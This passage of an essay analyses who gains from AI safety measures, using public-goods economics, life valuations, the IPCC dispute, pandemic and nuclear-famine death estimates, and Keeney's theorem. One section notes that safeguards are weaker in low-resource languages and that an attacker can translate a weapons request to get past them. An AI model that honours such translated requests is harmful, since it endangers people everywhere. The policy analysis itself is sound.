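The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed a different way to divide the cost in 1919. Under Lindahl shares, each party pays a price per unit equal to what the last unit is worth to it. North pays $40,000 a test and South pays $20,000. At those prices each province wants ten tests, so they no longer disagree about the number. North gains $180,000 and South gains $90,000.

Lindahl's method needs information that governments rarely have. If South's officials know that their bill depends on how much they say they value the tests, they have a reason to understate that value. The method also takes existing incomes as given. South's lower valuation could mean that its people face less danger from AI or that they have less money, and Lindahl's prices are the same in both cases.

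### Assigning the benefits of defence

In 1970 Henry Aaron and Martin McGuire used Lindahl's idea to estimate how much each income group gains from public goods. To measure a household's income from a private good, economists multiply the amount it consumes by the price. Public goods have no market price, so Aaron and McGuire instead used the household's valuation of the last unit, as Kaplow (2003) explains in *Public Goods and the Distribution of Income*.

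Nobody can observe those valuations directly, so the method relies on an assumption about utility, the economist's term for how well off people are. Economists usually assume that all households have the same tastes and that the utility they get from defence does not depend on what else they buy. An extra unit of defence then adds the same utility to every household. Economists convert that utility into dollars by dividing it by the utility of one more dollar, which is smaller for a rich household than for a poor one. If the utility of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income raised to the power *e*, the dollar benefit is proportional to income raised to the same power.

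The answer then depends almost entirely on *e*. The table compares a household on $20,000 a year with one on $200,000, and assumes a public good is worth $100 to the poorer household.

| Value of *e* | Benefit to the richer household | As a share of its income | As a share of the poorer household's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $316 | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| 1 | $1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | $3,162 | 1.6% | 0.5% |

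The same good looks progressive in the first row, because it adds proportionally more to the poorer household's income, and regressive in the last.

Aaron and McGuire had no measured value for the crucial parameter and could not reach a firm conclusion. Maital (1973), in *Public Goods and Income Distribution*, used three independent estimates of this parameter that agreed with one another. He found that the benefits of public goods in the United States in 1961 were regressive, and suggested that a government wanting to equalise incomes should supply fewer of them. Mann and Perlis (1977), in *Utility Functions, Public Goods, and Income Redistribution*, objected that the results of such studies depend on utility functions that researchers generally do not acknowledge using.

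Their objection affects what Maital's finding means as well as whether it is accurate. Under the usual assumption, both households in the table gain the same utility in every row. The dollar figure is larger for the richer household only because that household would miss each dollar less. Someone who cares about how well people live could therefore accept every number in the last row and still deny that the good favours the rich. The dollar figures are still needed to know how much each household would willingly contribute.

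Geoffrey Brennan challenged the method in 1976 because he preferred a different comparison with private goods, and Aaron and McGuire replied. Kaplow thinks the exchange could not be settled because neither side said what the estimates were for. His criticism is fair and also applies to claims about AI safety. The answer to "Who benefits most?" depends on whether the aim is to charge people for the benefit or to find out who is still in danger.

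### Kaplow's distribution-neutral financing

Kaplow proposes separating the public good from the question of redistribution. The government works out what the good is worth to people at each income level, then raises their income tax by exactly that amount. This leaves everyone as well off as before. If the good is worth more than it costs, the treasury has money left over, which it can return so that everybody gains.

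Kaplow begins with a public good worth $100 to each person. If it costs $90 per person, the government can charge everyone $90 and leave each person $10 better off. He then considers a larger police force that everyone values at 1 per cent of income, perhaps because richer people have more to steal. The matching tax is 1 per cent of income, so someone earning $30,000 pays $300 and someone earning $300,000 pays $3,000. People have no new reason to work less, because each additional $100 they earn adds $1 to their tax and $1 to the benefit they get from the police.

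Applied to the testing laboratory, the tax would take $580,000 from North and $290,000 from South. The total is $270,000 more than the tests cost, and the government could split this surplus equally between the two provinces.

| How the provinces pay for ten tests | North pays | South pays | North's net gain | South's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | $300,000 | $300,000 | $280,000 | −$10,000 |
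| Lindahl shares | $400,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| Kaplow's tax, then an equal rebate | $445,000 | $155,000 | $135,000 | $135,000 |

Lindahl's method charges each province for every test at the value of the last one to that province, so the province keeps the surplus on the earlier tests. Kaplow's tax first takes the whole surplus. How to divide it is a separate decision, and the equal rebate is only one option.

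Kaplow argues that because the tax cancels the unequal benefits, analysts can apply Samuelson's condition without giving extra weight to the poor. Experts on a public good can judge whether it is worth its cost, and experts on taxation can deal with inequality. He extends this to regulation, including rules that impose costs on companies and consumers without raising revenue. His approach also doesn't require comparing national defence with anarchy, because the tax only has to match the effects of a change from the present situation.

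The argument would be a strong defence of neutrality in AI safety policy if governments made the matching tax changes, but they usually don't. A legislature that requires companies to test their models does not normally amend the income tax at the same time. Kaplow knows this, and suggests that in the long run politics settles on a level of redistribution that no single project changes very much. That is plausible for one small programme in a country with a stable tax system, but it does little to help South if the even split stays in place for twenty years.

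The scheme also compensates people only according to income. Kaplow acknowledges that people who earn the same amount have different tastes, so those who prefer television can end up worse off after being taxed for better parks. This matters much more for AI. Two nurses on the same salary may use the same chatbot, one in English and the other in a language it handles badly, but an income tax would adjust for both by the same amount.

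National borders also make unequal gains harder to offset. The United States can adjust taxes between Mississippi and Massachusetts, but no government can do this between Rwanda and the United States. Foreign aid could serve the same purpose as the matching tax, but donors would have to agree to it. When a good is supposed to benefit all of humanity, differences in how much countries gain from it are therefore likely to persist.

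### What a small cut in risk is worth in dollars

A safety measure often benefits people by slightly reducing each person's chance of dying. Economists put a monetary value on this benefit using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. The third assessment report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average, so the value of a statistical life in that community is $1 million.

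Suppose an AI safety measure cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. It protects two groups of the same size equally, saving one life on average for every 10,000 people in each. But if the value of a statistical life is $10 million in the first group and $500,000 in the second, the measure is worth $1,000 to each person in the first and $50 to each person in the second.

If everyone pays $100, people in the first group come out $900 ahead and people in the second $50 behind. The measure easily passes Samuelson's test, since a pair with one person from each group would pay up to $1,050 for something that costs them $200. Lindahl shares would charge the two about $190 and $10 for the same measure, and both would gain. The second group loses under equal payments only because of how the cost is divided.

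The dollar values can also determine whether a group gets any protection. Suppose the measure could cover each group separately at $100 per person, saving the same number of lives for the same total cost. An analyst would approve it for the first group, where it is worth ten times its cost, and reject it for the second, where it is worth half its cost.

Differences this large are common in practice. Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found only 26 studies of how people in low- and middle-income countries value their own risks, although they searched across 172 countries. Analysts usually start from a value for a rich country instead and adjust it for income:

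value in target country = value in base country × (target income ÷ base income)^elasticity

The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life measures how quickly that value changes with income. At an elasticity of 1, a country with half the income gets half the value. The United States Department of Transportation used a value of $9.6 million in 2015, when national income per head was $57,900. For a country with an income of $2,000 a head, that implies a value of about $330,000 at an elasticity of 1, $650,000 at 0.8 and $170,000 at 1.2. The $330,000 estimate therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of elasticity, and there are few local studies to check it against.

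Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman, whose work Robinson and colleagues review, also started from $9.6 million. Using an income elasticity of 1, they calculated the value of a statistical life in 189 countries, from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. At those values, reducing the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is worth $4.50 to an average person in Burundi and $1,830 to one in Bermuda. Averages for groups of countries vary less. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, which draws on 277 studies, puts the value at about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and between $7.1 million and $8.5 million in OECD and other high-income countries.

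### The dispute over the 1995 climate assessment

These differences caused an international row when the IPCC was preparing its second assessment of climate change. Economists writing a chapter on the social costs of warming had valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones, according to the journalist Fred Pearce in *Global row over value of human life* (1995). In Geneva in July 1995, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the work. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already told ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". R. K. Pachauri of India's Tata Energy Research Institute had co-written the chapter, Down To Earth reported, so the dispute did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries.

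Critics thought the figures could determine whether the world acted on climate change. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, calculated that the economists' methods put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of world output. Preventing it would cost more than 2 per cent, so governments could conclude that doing little was cheaper. He also pointed out that the valuations assumed poor countries would stay poor, while other IPCC work on future emissions assumed they would grow richer, which would make their people willing to pay more for safety.

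The economist David Pearce of University College London, a lead author of the chapter, refused to revise it. He said a common value might be legitimate, but the IPCC had not asked for one, and averaging the values would barely change the overall conclusions. He saw no scientific basis for using the highest value for everyone. The Times Higher Education reported that the summary's writers had nevertheless added a statement that the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally.

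Both claims can be true because there is more than one way to value lives equally. Suppose a disaster kills 100 people in a world with four poor people for every rich one.

| Who dies | $1.5 million per rich life, $100,000 per poor life | World average of $380,000 for every life | $1.5 million for every life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rich, 80 poor | $38 million | $38 million | $150 million |
| 5 rich, 95 poor | $17 million | $38 million | $150 million |

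When deaths are proportional to population, replacing the unequal values with their average doesn't change the total loss, which supports David Pearce's point about averaging. Using the higher value for everyone makes the loss about four times as large, enough to reverse a close decision. But Pearce's point depends on where people die. In the second row, most of the victims are poor, and the unequal values give less than half the loss that the average gives.

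The IPCC later changed its approach. Its third assessment recommended using average world income in such studies, to treat all human beings as equal (IPCC 2007). The OECD still recommends national values for policies that affect several countries, but accepts that a common value may be justified where governments want similar deaths to receive similar consideration.

### Willingness to pay and worth

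Economists have a standard reply to the charge that they price some lives below others. David Pearce told the Times Higher Education that the chapter "simply says that people value risks differently", and that income affects those valuations. Robinson and colleagues explain that the value of a statistical life is the rate at which people exchange their own money for small changes in their own risk of death, not what a person, a society or a government thinks it is worth to prevent a certain death. An average American would pay close to $1,000 to reduce that risk by 1 in 10,000. In some poor countries that would be most or all of a year's income, and someone who spent it this way would have little or nothing left for food.

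This reply is right about what the figures measure, and it gives a good reason to use local values when the people protected also pay for the protection. If a poor country's government spends its taxpayers' money as though they would pay as much for safety as Americans do, it will have to take that money from clinics and schools, which may save more lives. Charging people $100 for something worth $50 to them also leaves them worse off.

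The case is much weaker when somebody else creates the risk or pays for reducing it. A factory owner who pollutes a river cannot defend a cheap filter by saying that the people downstream are too poor to buy a better one. Their willingness to pay reflects how much money they have, and the owner decides how much danger they face. Many critics of the climate chapter saw global warming this way. The Independent reported an admission in the documents themselves that the calculations "reflect discrimination against the less well off".

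AI developers are often in a similar position. Suppose a company in California is considering a safeguard that would cost $1 million and save one life on average. At Viscusi and Masterman's values, the company should install it if the life is in Bermuda but not if it is in Burundi. Nobody in Burundi would be paying for the safeguard, so the usual reason for using the lower value does not apply. Using a common value or applying equity weights would remove most of the difference. Keeping the national figures breaks neutral weighting in practice, even if nobody involved believes that a life in Burundi is worth less.

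### Safeguards in different languages

Many AI safeguards rely on language, so the language people use, as well as their money, can affect how much they benefit from the same safeguard. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests partly by showing it examples, and they often add filters that scan what users write and what the model answers. The training and the filters are both likely to work best in languages for which developers have plenty of text and people to check the results.

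Digital Trends, summarising a report by the news site Rest of World, says that safeguards which reliably catch harmful requests in English may perform worse or be easier to get around in languages with little training data. Models can also produce false information more often in those languages. The article names no models and gives no failure rates, so it supports the claim that models are less safe in these languages but doesn't show by how much. Its most concrete example is from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation in Tigrinya turned antibiotics into insecticides, the error Liz Orembo cites, and confused smallpox with syphilis.

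A failure rate would show how much the gap matters to users. For example, if a filter caught 99 out of 100 dangerous answers in English and 90 out of 100 in another language, people who use the second language would see ten dangerous answers for every one that an English speaker sees. An overall average would hide this difference if most of the test questions were in English.

Who bears the risk from a weak safeguard depends on what the safeguard is for. If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose in Tigrinya, the patient suffers, and English speakers are unaffected. But if the safeguard is meant to stop people from building a biological weapon, an attacker in any country can translate a request into the language where the safeguard works worst. Everyone, including people who speak only English, then has only as much protection as the safeguard provides in that language.

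Developers therefore have more reason to fix one problem than the other. Blocking weapons requests in Tigrinya benefits their customers in rich countries, so even a company that cares only about those customers should want to do it. Those customers gain nothing from correct medical advice in Tigrinya. Under commercial pressure alone, a company may block the weapons requests, which threaten everyone, without correcting the medical advice, which threatens only Tigrinya speakers.

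### Who can test a frontier model

Governments also differ in how much they can learn about the AI systems their citizens use. Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, said at a discussion of AI governance during the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "most states cannot assess a frontier model today," according to KT Press, a Rwandan news outlet. He did not expect this to change for years. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and only a few companies build them.

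Nsengiyumva described two conversations about AI safety, one among the leading companies and one among the governments competing over the technology. Most countries take part in neither, though they will use the systems, come to depend on them and suffer when they fail. He argued that these countries should not simply trust that a system developed elsewhere will work safely for their own populations and conditions. Joining the negotiations does not help a government much if it cannot check what the others say, and he called inclusion without capacity "ceremonial". He accepted the case for slowing the most advanced development, but objected that a handful of companies and countries would set the pace.

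His remedy is for African countries to test advanced systems together, and Rwanda has offered its National AI Agency as a regional centre for this. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at the same discussion that African countries do not each need a frontier model but do need enough expertise to make meaningful choices about the systems in use there. Rwanda has an interest in hosting such a centre, and Nsengiyumva's claim about most states is a political judgment, not a count. But the general picture is hard to doubt, given how few countries in the Global South belong to the international network of AI safety institutes.

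Regions can share the results of some AI safety tests, much as many small countries save a great deal of money by accepting medicines that larger countries' regulators have approved. The case for sharing is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If a British laboratory finds that a model can help design a virus, the finding is as useful in Kigali as in London. But medicines act on human bodies, which are much the same everywhere, while an AI system, as Orembo points out, can be safe in one country and dangerous in another. Regions therefore have most reason to run their own tests for failures that depend on local conditions. For example, a British test of whether a chatbot recognises a medical emergency in English is little evidence of how it would do in Kinyarwanda.

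### Complementary capacity

A radio broadcast is a public good, but someone without a radio cannot hear it. To benefit from many AI safety goods, people also need resources or skills of their own, which can be called complementary capacity. A warning about an unsafe model helps people who can read it and can switch to an alternative. A published test method helps a government with engineers who can run it, and a software fix helps an organisation with staff who can install it.

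Suppose two hospitals use the same software. Its maker discovers a flaw with the help of an AI model and publishes a free fix that anyone can download. The first hospital installs it in three days, but the second, which shares one technician with five other hospitals, takes 60. Criminals study the fix to find the flaw and have a working attack after ten days. The second hospital is then exposed to the attack for 50 days, while the first is never exposed. The second might even have been safer during that time if the maker had published nothing and the criminals had taken a year to find the flaw themselves. The maker still has good reason to publish, since most users gain and criminals may find the flaw anyway.

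Early access can add to this advantage. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, lets selected organisations use a powerful model to find flaws in their software. Such programmes give a head start to organisations that are often already well staffed.

Small gaps in capacity also compound when a good passes through several stages. Suppose a warning helps only if officials understand it, testers confirm the problem and technicians fix it. A country with a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each stage gets the full benefit about 86 per cent of the time. A country with a 50 per cent chance at each stage gets it 12.5 per cent of the time. The first country is less than twice as likely to succeed at any one stage, but almost seven times as likely to be protected.

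Some AI safety goods need no complement. If a company decides not to release a model that could help someone start a pandemic, people everywhere are safer without doing anything. Rwanda needs no testers to benefit from that decision, although it would need them to check that the company had kept its word. Capacity matters more for measures that detect problems or help people respond to them than for measures that remove a danger at its source.

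Lack of capacity also distorts the valuations that Samuelson's condition adds up. In the example of the two provinces, South valued each laboratory test at half as much as North did. Perhaps South has no engineers who can act on the results. If so, an analyst who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that South's people did not much care about AI safety. If South hired engineers and then valued the tests as highly as North, the laboratory should run twelve tests instead of ten. With the cost split evenly, each province would gain $288,000, before South paid its engineers. That would be $8,000 more than North gained from ten tests, which left South with a loss of $10,000.

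## Who gains when catastrophe becomes less likely

Some AI safety goods protect people who have no engineers, money or influence of their own. The clearest example is a lower risk of human extinction, which benefits everyone because extinction would kill rich and poor alike. This is the best argument that reducing catastrophic risk is distributively neutral, but it applies only to extinction. Most events that governments would call catastrophes leave survivors (the legal thresholds in California and New York start at 51 casualties), and a person's chance of surviving depends on things like age, income and where they live.

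### The argument from extinction

Suppose there is a 10 in 1,000 chance that an AI system kills everyone in the next ten years, and a safety measure cuts that to 9 in 1,000. Everyone's chance of dying this way falls by the same 1 in 1,000, because when an event kills either everybody or nobody, each person's chance of dying in it is the chance that it happens. Preventing extinction therefore doesn't involve choosing whom to protect, as the council in the flood example had to do when it chose one bank of the river over the other.

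The justification looks neutral too, since people can support the measure without thinking that anyone else's life matters less. It also meets the stricter standard of giving each person a sufficient reason of their own, at least while the measure costs little.

Equal cuts in risk can still bring unequal gains, as three hypothetical people show.

| Person | Cut in risk of death | Average years gained | Average QALYs gained |
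|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, 60 years left, in full health | 1 in 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Aged 20, 60 years left, quality score of 0.6 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Aged 80, 8 years left, in full health | 1 in 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The healthy 20-year-old gains about 22 days of life on average, and the 80-year-old about three. The gap can widen if the measure works only against dangers 20 years away, because the 80-year-old then gains almost nothing.

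A defender of neutrality can reply that all three people would lose all of their remaining life, and that this is the loss that matters. The reply is fairly convincing about the second person, because concluding from the last column that survival is worth less to people in poor health repeats the mistake that critics find in QALYs. It is less convincing about age. A permanent policy that favours the young can treat people equally over their whole lives, since everyone is young once, but a single measure taken this year cannot.

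Counting future people changes the distribution of benefits much more. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and another 800 billion would live after them. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000 then saves 8 million present lives on average and makes 800 million future lives possible. People alive today would get about 1 per cent of the benefit and pay the whole cost. Philosophers disagree about whether the rest of the benefit goes to anyone, since a person who never exists has arguably lost nothing.

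In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on the longtermist argument, because many people reject its premise and it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies. They prefer to count benefits to people in the ordinary way, and calculate that about 80 per cent of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans already alive in 2025.

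Shulman and Thornley leave room for some spending on what they call pure longtermist goods, which improve humanity's long-term prospects without doing much for the present generation. Their main example is refuges designed to help civilisation recover. Suppose a refuge for 8,000 people would ensure that humanity survived a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance of happening. It would cut the risk of extinction almost to zero, but everyone outside would be as likely to die as before. The argument from extinction therefore applies to measures that stop a disaster, but not to those that only ensure some people survive it. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for refuges only when their citizens are willing to.

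### When some people survive

Shulman and Thornley's main calculation is about catastrophes that many people would survive. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, in a world of fewer than 9 billion. To find out what prevention is worth to Americans, they assume everyone in the world is equally likely to die, so each person has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens.

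On that assumption, cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade saves 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, and discount the total by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which gives a benefit of $646 billion. They estimate that a programme of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and cut the risk by at least this much, so its benefits would exceed its cost.

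If Americans were only half as likely to die as the assumption implies, the benefit would fall to $323 billion, and the programme could fail the cost-benefit test. This does little to weaken Shulman and Thornley's conclusion, because they think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and with that figure the programme passes easily even if the risk to Americans is halved. But differences in risk matter a good deal for neutrality, because a group with half the average risk gets half the average protection.

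AI could make pandemics and nuclear war more likely, and researchers have estimated how deaths would be distributed in each. Somebody might start a pandemic with a model's help. For nuclear war, the recommendations that Shulman and Thornley pass on include a commitment to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons.

### Deaths in an influenza pandemic

The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed people in some countries at more than 30 times the rate in others. Murray, Lopez, Chin and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, used this variation to estimate who would have died if a similar virus had spread in 2004. They calculated excess mortality, meaning deaths above the normal number, for countries with good death registers from the period. They then fitted a regression relating excess mortality to income per head and applied the results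 to the world in 2004.

One study projected that a flu pandemic would kill 62 million people. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, 96 per cent of the deaths would be in low-income countries and 86 per cent among people under 45. Scientific American's *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People* gave a higher possible total but the same 96 per cent share for the developing world. Of the 62 million deaths, about 59.5 million would be in poorer countries and 2.5 million in rich ones. If 85 per cent of the world's people live in the poorer countries, each of them is roughly four times as likely to die as someone in a rich country, and gains about four times as much protection when the pandemic becomes less likely.

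CIDRAP's *1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* reported the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's doubts about the estimate. He said nobody knew how pandemic influenza would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV, a virus that did not exist in 1918. If it killed many of them, deaths in Africa could be even higher than projected. He also noted that the assumed link between income and mortality implied a death rate in the developed world only a third of the 1918 rate, which he thought "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion".

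Covid-19 partly supports that second doubt. Shulman and Thornley cite more than 1.2 million confirmed deaths in the United States, about half of what Murray and colleagues projected for all rich countries in a pandemic on the scale of 1918. The comparison is imperfect because Covid-19 was most dangerous to old people, and rich countries have proportionally more of them, while the 1918 virus killed many young adults. An engineered virus need not resemble either. The 96 per cent figure is good evidence that poverty makes pandemics deadlier, but not a reliable forecast of how deaths in the next one would be divided.

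### Famine after a nuclear war

The deaths from a nuclear famine would follow a different pattern. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. A famine model published in 2022, which Shulman and Thornley cite, covers six possible wars, producing between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot. It uses changes in temperature, rainfall and sunlight from a climate model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a separate model to estimate fish catches. It then calculates how much food each country would have in the second year, assuming that people had eaten all stored food and that countries had stopped trading food.

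In the largest modelled war between India and Pakistan, 500 weapons produce 47 million tonnes of soot. The explosions kill 164 million people, and by the end of the second year about 2.5 billion have no food. In a war between the United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons produce 150 million tonnes of soot. The explosions kill 360 million people, and more than 5 billion have no food, out of a modelled population of 6.7 billion. The table shows how the food supply changes if people eat half of the crops that now go to livestock.

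| Change in food calories in the second year | 27 million tonnes of soot | 47 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | −81% | −89% | −99% |
| United States | −33% | −79% | −99% |
| United Kingdom | −27% | −72% | −94% |
| India | +3% | −18% | −65% |
| World | −17% | −37% | −77% |

Income offers little protection here. Cooling damages harvests most at high northern latitudes, where many rich countries are, so the United Kingdom loses four times as large a share of its food as India does, even in a war that India is fighting. These figures leave out ruined roads, radioactive contamination and other local damage, which would probably outweigh the food losses in the countries at war. Australia does unusually well because it relies heavily on wheat, and its wheat harvest falls only slightly or even grows. Many poor countries in Africa and the Middle East depend on imported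 food and would suffer badly once exporters stopped selling.

The severity of the famine also depends heavily on how people use the remaining food. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now grown for livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. The modellers think equal sharing is unlikely. An agreement to keep food moving between countries after a disaster could therefore save many lives without making war less likely, and most of its benefit would go to countries that cannot feed themselves.

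Researchers dispute these numbers. Shulman and Thornley note that some doubt nuclear war would affect the atmosphere so severely. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower risk of nuclear winter and a better chance that emergency measures would reduce starvation, although he and Thornley still expect deaths in the billions. The modellers left out greenhouses, hardier crops and alternative foods such as seaweed, which could save lives, as well as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could cause more deaths. Both sets of factors would affect some countries more than others.

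The model suggests that Americans could be more likely than average to die in a nuclear famine, but Murray and colleagues' estimate suggests they would be much less likely than average to die in a pandemic. Assuming equal risk may be a reasonable compromise for the single total in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, but it hides these two very different distributions.

### Counting lives and counting property

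Preventing a pandemic like the one Murray and colleagues describe would mostly help poor countries if the benefit is counted in lives, but counting it in dollars can reverse this. Suppose an analyst values each life at $9.6 million in a rich country and $330,000 in a poor one, as in the earlier comparison. The 2.5 million deaths in rich countries, 4 per cent of the total, then count as a loss of about $24 trillion, compared with about $20 trillion for the 59.5 million deaths in poor countries.

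Property tilts the count further towards the rich. Imagine an AI-run attack on the power grids of two countries with 10 million people each, in which both lose 1 per cent of their property. Property is worth $300,000 a head in the rich country and $10,000 in the poor one, so the losses are $30 billion and $1 billion. Hospitals in the rich country have generators, and 5,000 people die there, compared with 20,000 in the poor country. A measure that cuts the chance of the attack by one percentage point would save on average:

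| | Rich country | Poor country | Poor country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 50 | 200 | 80% |
| Property | $300 million | $10 million | 3% |

An advocate could truthfully call this measure a programme for the poor or a subsidy for the rich, depending on whether the benefits are counted in lives or dollars. The choice of unit also affects how countries might share the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion project that would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would cost the United States more than it was worth to Americans, but a coalition of countries could split the cost and gain on net. Poor countries might owe most of the money if each country paid in proportion to the lives saved there. Rich countries would owe more under a split based on dollar benefits, and most of the lives saved would still be in poor countries.

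### Keeney's theorem

Reducing catastrophic risk can also conflict with sharing risk fairly, even when the expected number of deaths stays the same. Ralph Keeney proved a general version of this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). In the simplest case, a planner must choose between two policies that affect two people. Under the first, one named person dies for certain and the other is safe. Under the second, each faces an independent 50 per cent risk of death. Both policies lead to one death on average.

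The second policy shares the risk more fairly, but it creates a 1 in 4 chance that both people die, a 1 in 2 chance that one dies and a 1 in 4 chance that neither does. Sharing the risk partially also creates a chance that both die, which is 9 per cent if one person's risk is 90 per cent and the other's is 10 per cent, and 21 per cent if their risks are 70 and 30 per cent.

To see the conflict in general, let B(1) stand for how bad the planner thinks one death is and B(2) for how bad two are, with no deaths counting as zero. The planner prefers the shared risk only if

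½B(1) + ¼B(2) < B(1)

which simplifies to B(2) < 2B(1). Someone who prefers the fairer policy must therefore think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. Someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes thinks the opposite, that two deaths together are more than twice as bad. No planner can consistently hold both views.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The expected number of deaths stays the same.
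- One person's death makes another's neither more nor less likely, both before and after the change.
- The planner judges outcomes only by how many people die.
- Fairness means narrowing the gap between people's individual risks.

The third assumption causes trouble even with only two people. Suppose the planner tosses a coin to decide which of them dies. Most people would surely find this fairer than naming the victim in advance, but exactly one person dies either way, so a planner who looks only at the number of deaths must be indifferent between the two methods. Keeney and Winkler's *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) distinguished the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk from the fairness of the outcome. Fishburn's *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) examined six principles of fairness between two people exposed to a public hazard and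 worked out which of them are compatible.

The single coin also breaks the second assumption, because one person's death guarantees the other's survival. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, studied what happens when risks are linked. In their example, one person starts with a 1 in 2 risk and the other with a 1 in 4 risk, and the two risks are independent, so there is a 1 in 8 chance that both die. The planner then gives each person a 3 in 8 risk. The effect on the worst outcome depends on how the new risks are connected:

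| After both risks become 3 in 8 | Chance that both die | Chance that one dies | Chance that neither dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two never die together | 0 | 6 in 8 | 2 in 8 |
| A slight tendency not to die together | 1 in 8 | 4 in 8 | 3 in 8 |
| Either both die or neither does | 3 in 8 | 0 | 5 in 8 |

In the first row, fairness and avoiding catastrophe go together. In the second, sharing the risk more equally leaves the chance of two deaths unchanged. In the last row, the outcome is worse than Keeney's theorem would suggest. For two people, Bernard and colleagues proved that equalising risk makes the outcome more catastrophic exactly when the new correlation between the risks exceeds a threshold, about −0.07 in this example.

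Keeney's conflict is guaranteed when risks are fully independent, but otherwise has to be checked case by case. With three or more people, the conflict can be absent even when no two people's risks are correlated. Bernard and colleagues give a case in which every pair is uncorrelated before and after a fairer division of risk, yet the chance that all three people die falls from 1 in 8 to zero. The number of deaths becomes more variable, but not more catastrophic by their definition.

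Modern technology often links risks that used to be separate. Bernard and colleagues imagine a car navigation system that makes up for differences in driving skill, so that good and bad drivers face similar risks. If a software fault could make it fail in every car on the same day, the system would make drivers' risks more equal but also make accidents more likely to happen together. An AI system that thousands of hospitals used to check prescriptions might similarly bring the worst hospitals up to the standard of the best while exposing all of them to the same error.

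In an extinction event, everyone dies. Each person therefore faces the same risk, so the risk can't be distributed more fairly, and the outcome is as catastrophic as possible. Lowering the chance of extinction also lowers expected deaths, so Keeney's theorem does not apply, and a planner can pursue it without giving up any fairness. Fairness and preventing catastrophe conflict again in the case of the refuge for 8,000 people, which prevents extinction by giving a few people a much better chance of survival than everyone else. Choosing the occupants by lottery would restore equal chances, but a working refuge might need people with particular skills.

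Whether the conflict matters in practice also depends on how many people care about avoiding catastrophes as such. A short follow-up to Keeney's paper, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), compared the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population with an independent risk for each member that also added up to one expected death. The answers suggested that most people were averse to catastrophe and preferred the certain loss. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a later review by Rheinberger and Treich of a wider range of studies from psychology and economics, found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. If the review is right, most people would not see a single accident that kills 100 as worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each, and avoiding catastrophes would compete less with fairness. Extinction could still be an exception, since it leaves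 nobody to rebuild.

### Who decides what counts as existential

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a different objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They accept that global catastrophes need study, but argue that a small field with an unrepresentative moral outlook has too much influence over what counts as an existential risk. They say the field's dominant approach, which they call techno-utopian, mixes research on human extinction with longtermist ethics and a particular hope for a technologically advanced future. They argue that this could encourage dangerous or undemocratic policies in the name of survival.

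Whether preventing an existential catastrophe is neutral depends partly on what counts as one. Shulman and Thornley follow the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies on any view, but whether other outcomes qualify depends on what someone thinks humanity should become. If people lived contentedly for a million years in small farming communities, someone who hoped for settlements in space might think humanity had lost most of its potential, while someone else might see nothing wrong. A policy meant to prevent that future would fail the test of neutral justification, because it would assume that one group's idea of a good life was worth more than another's.

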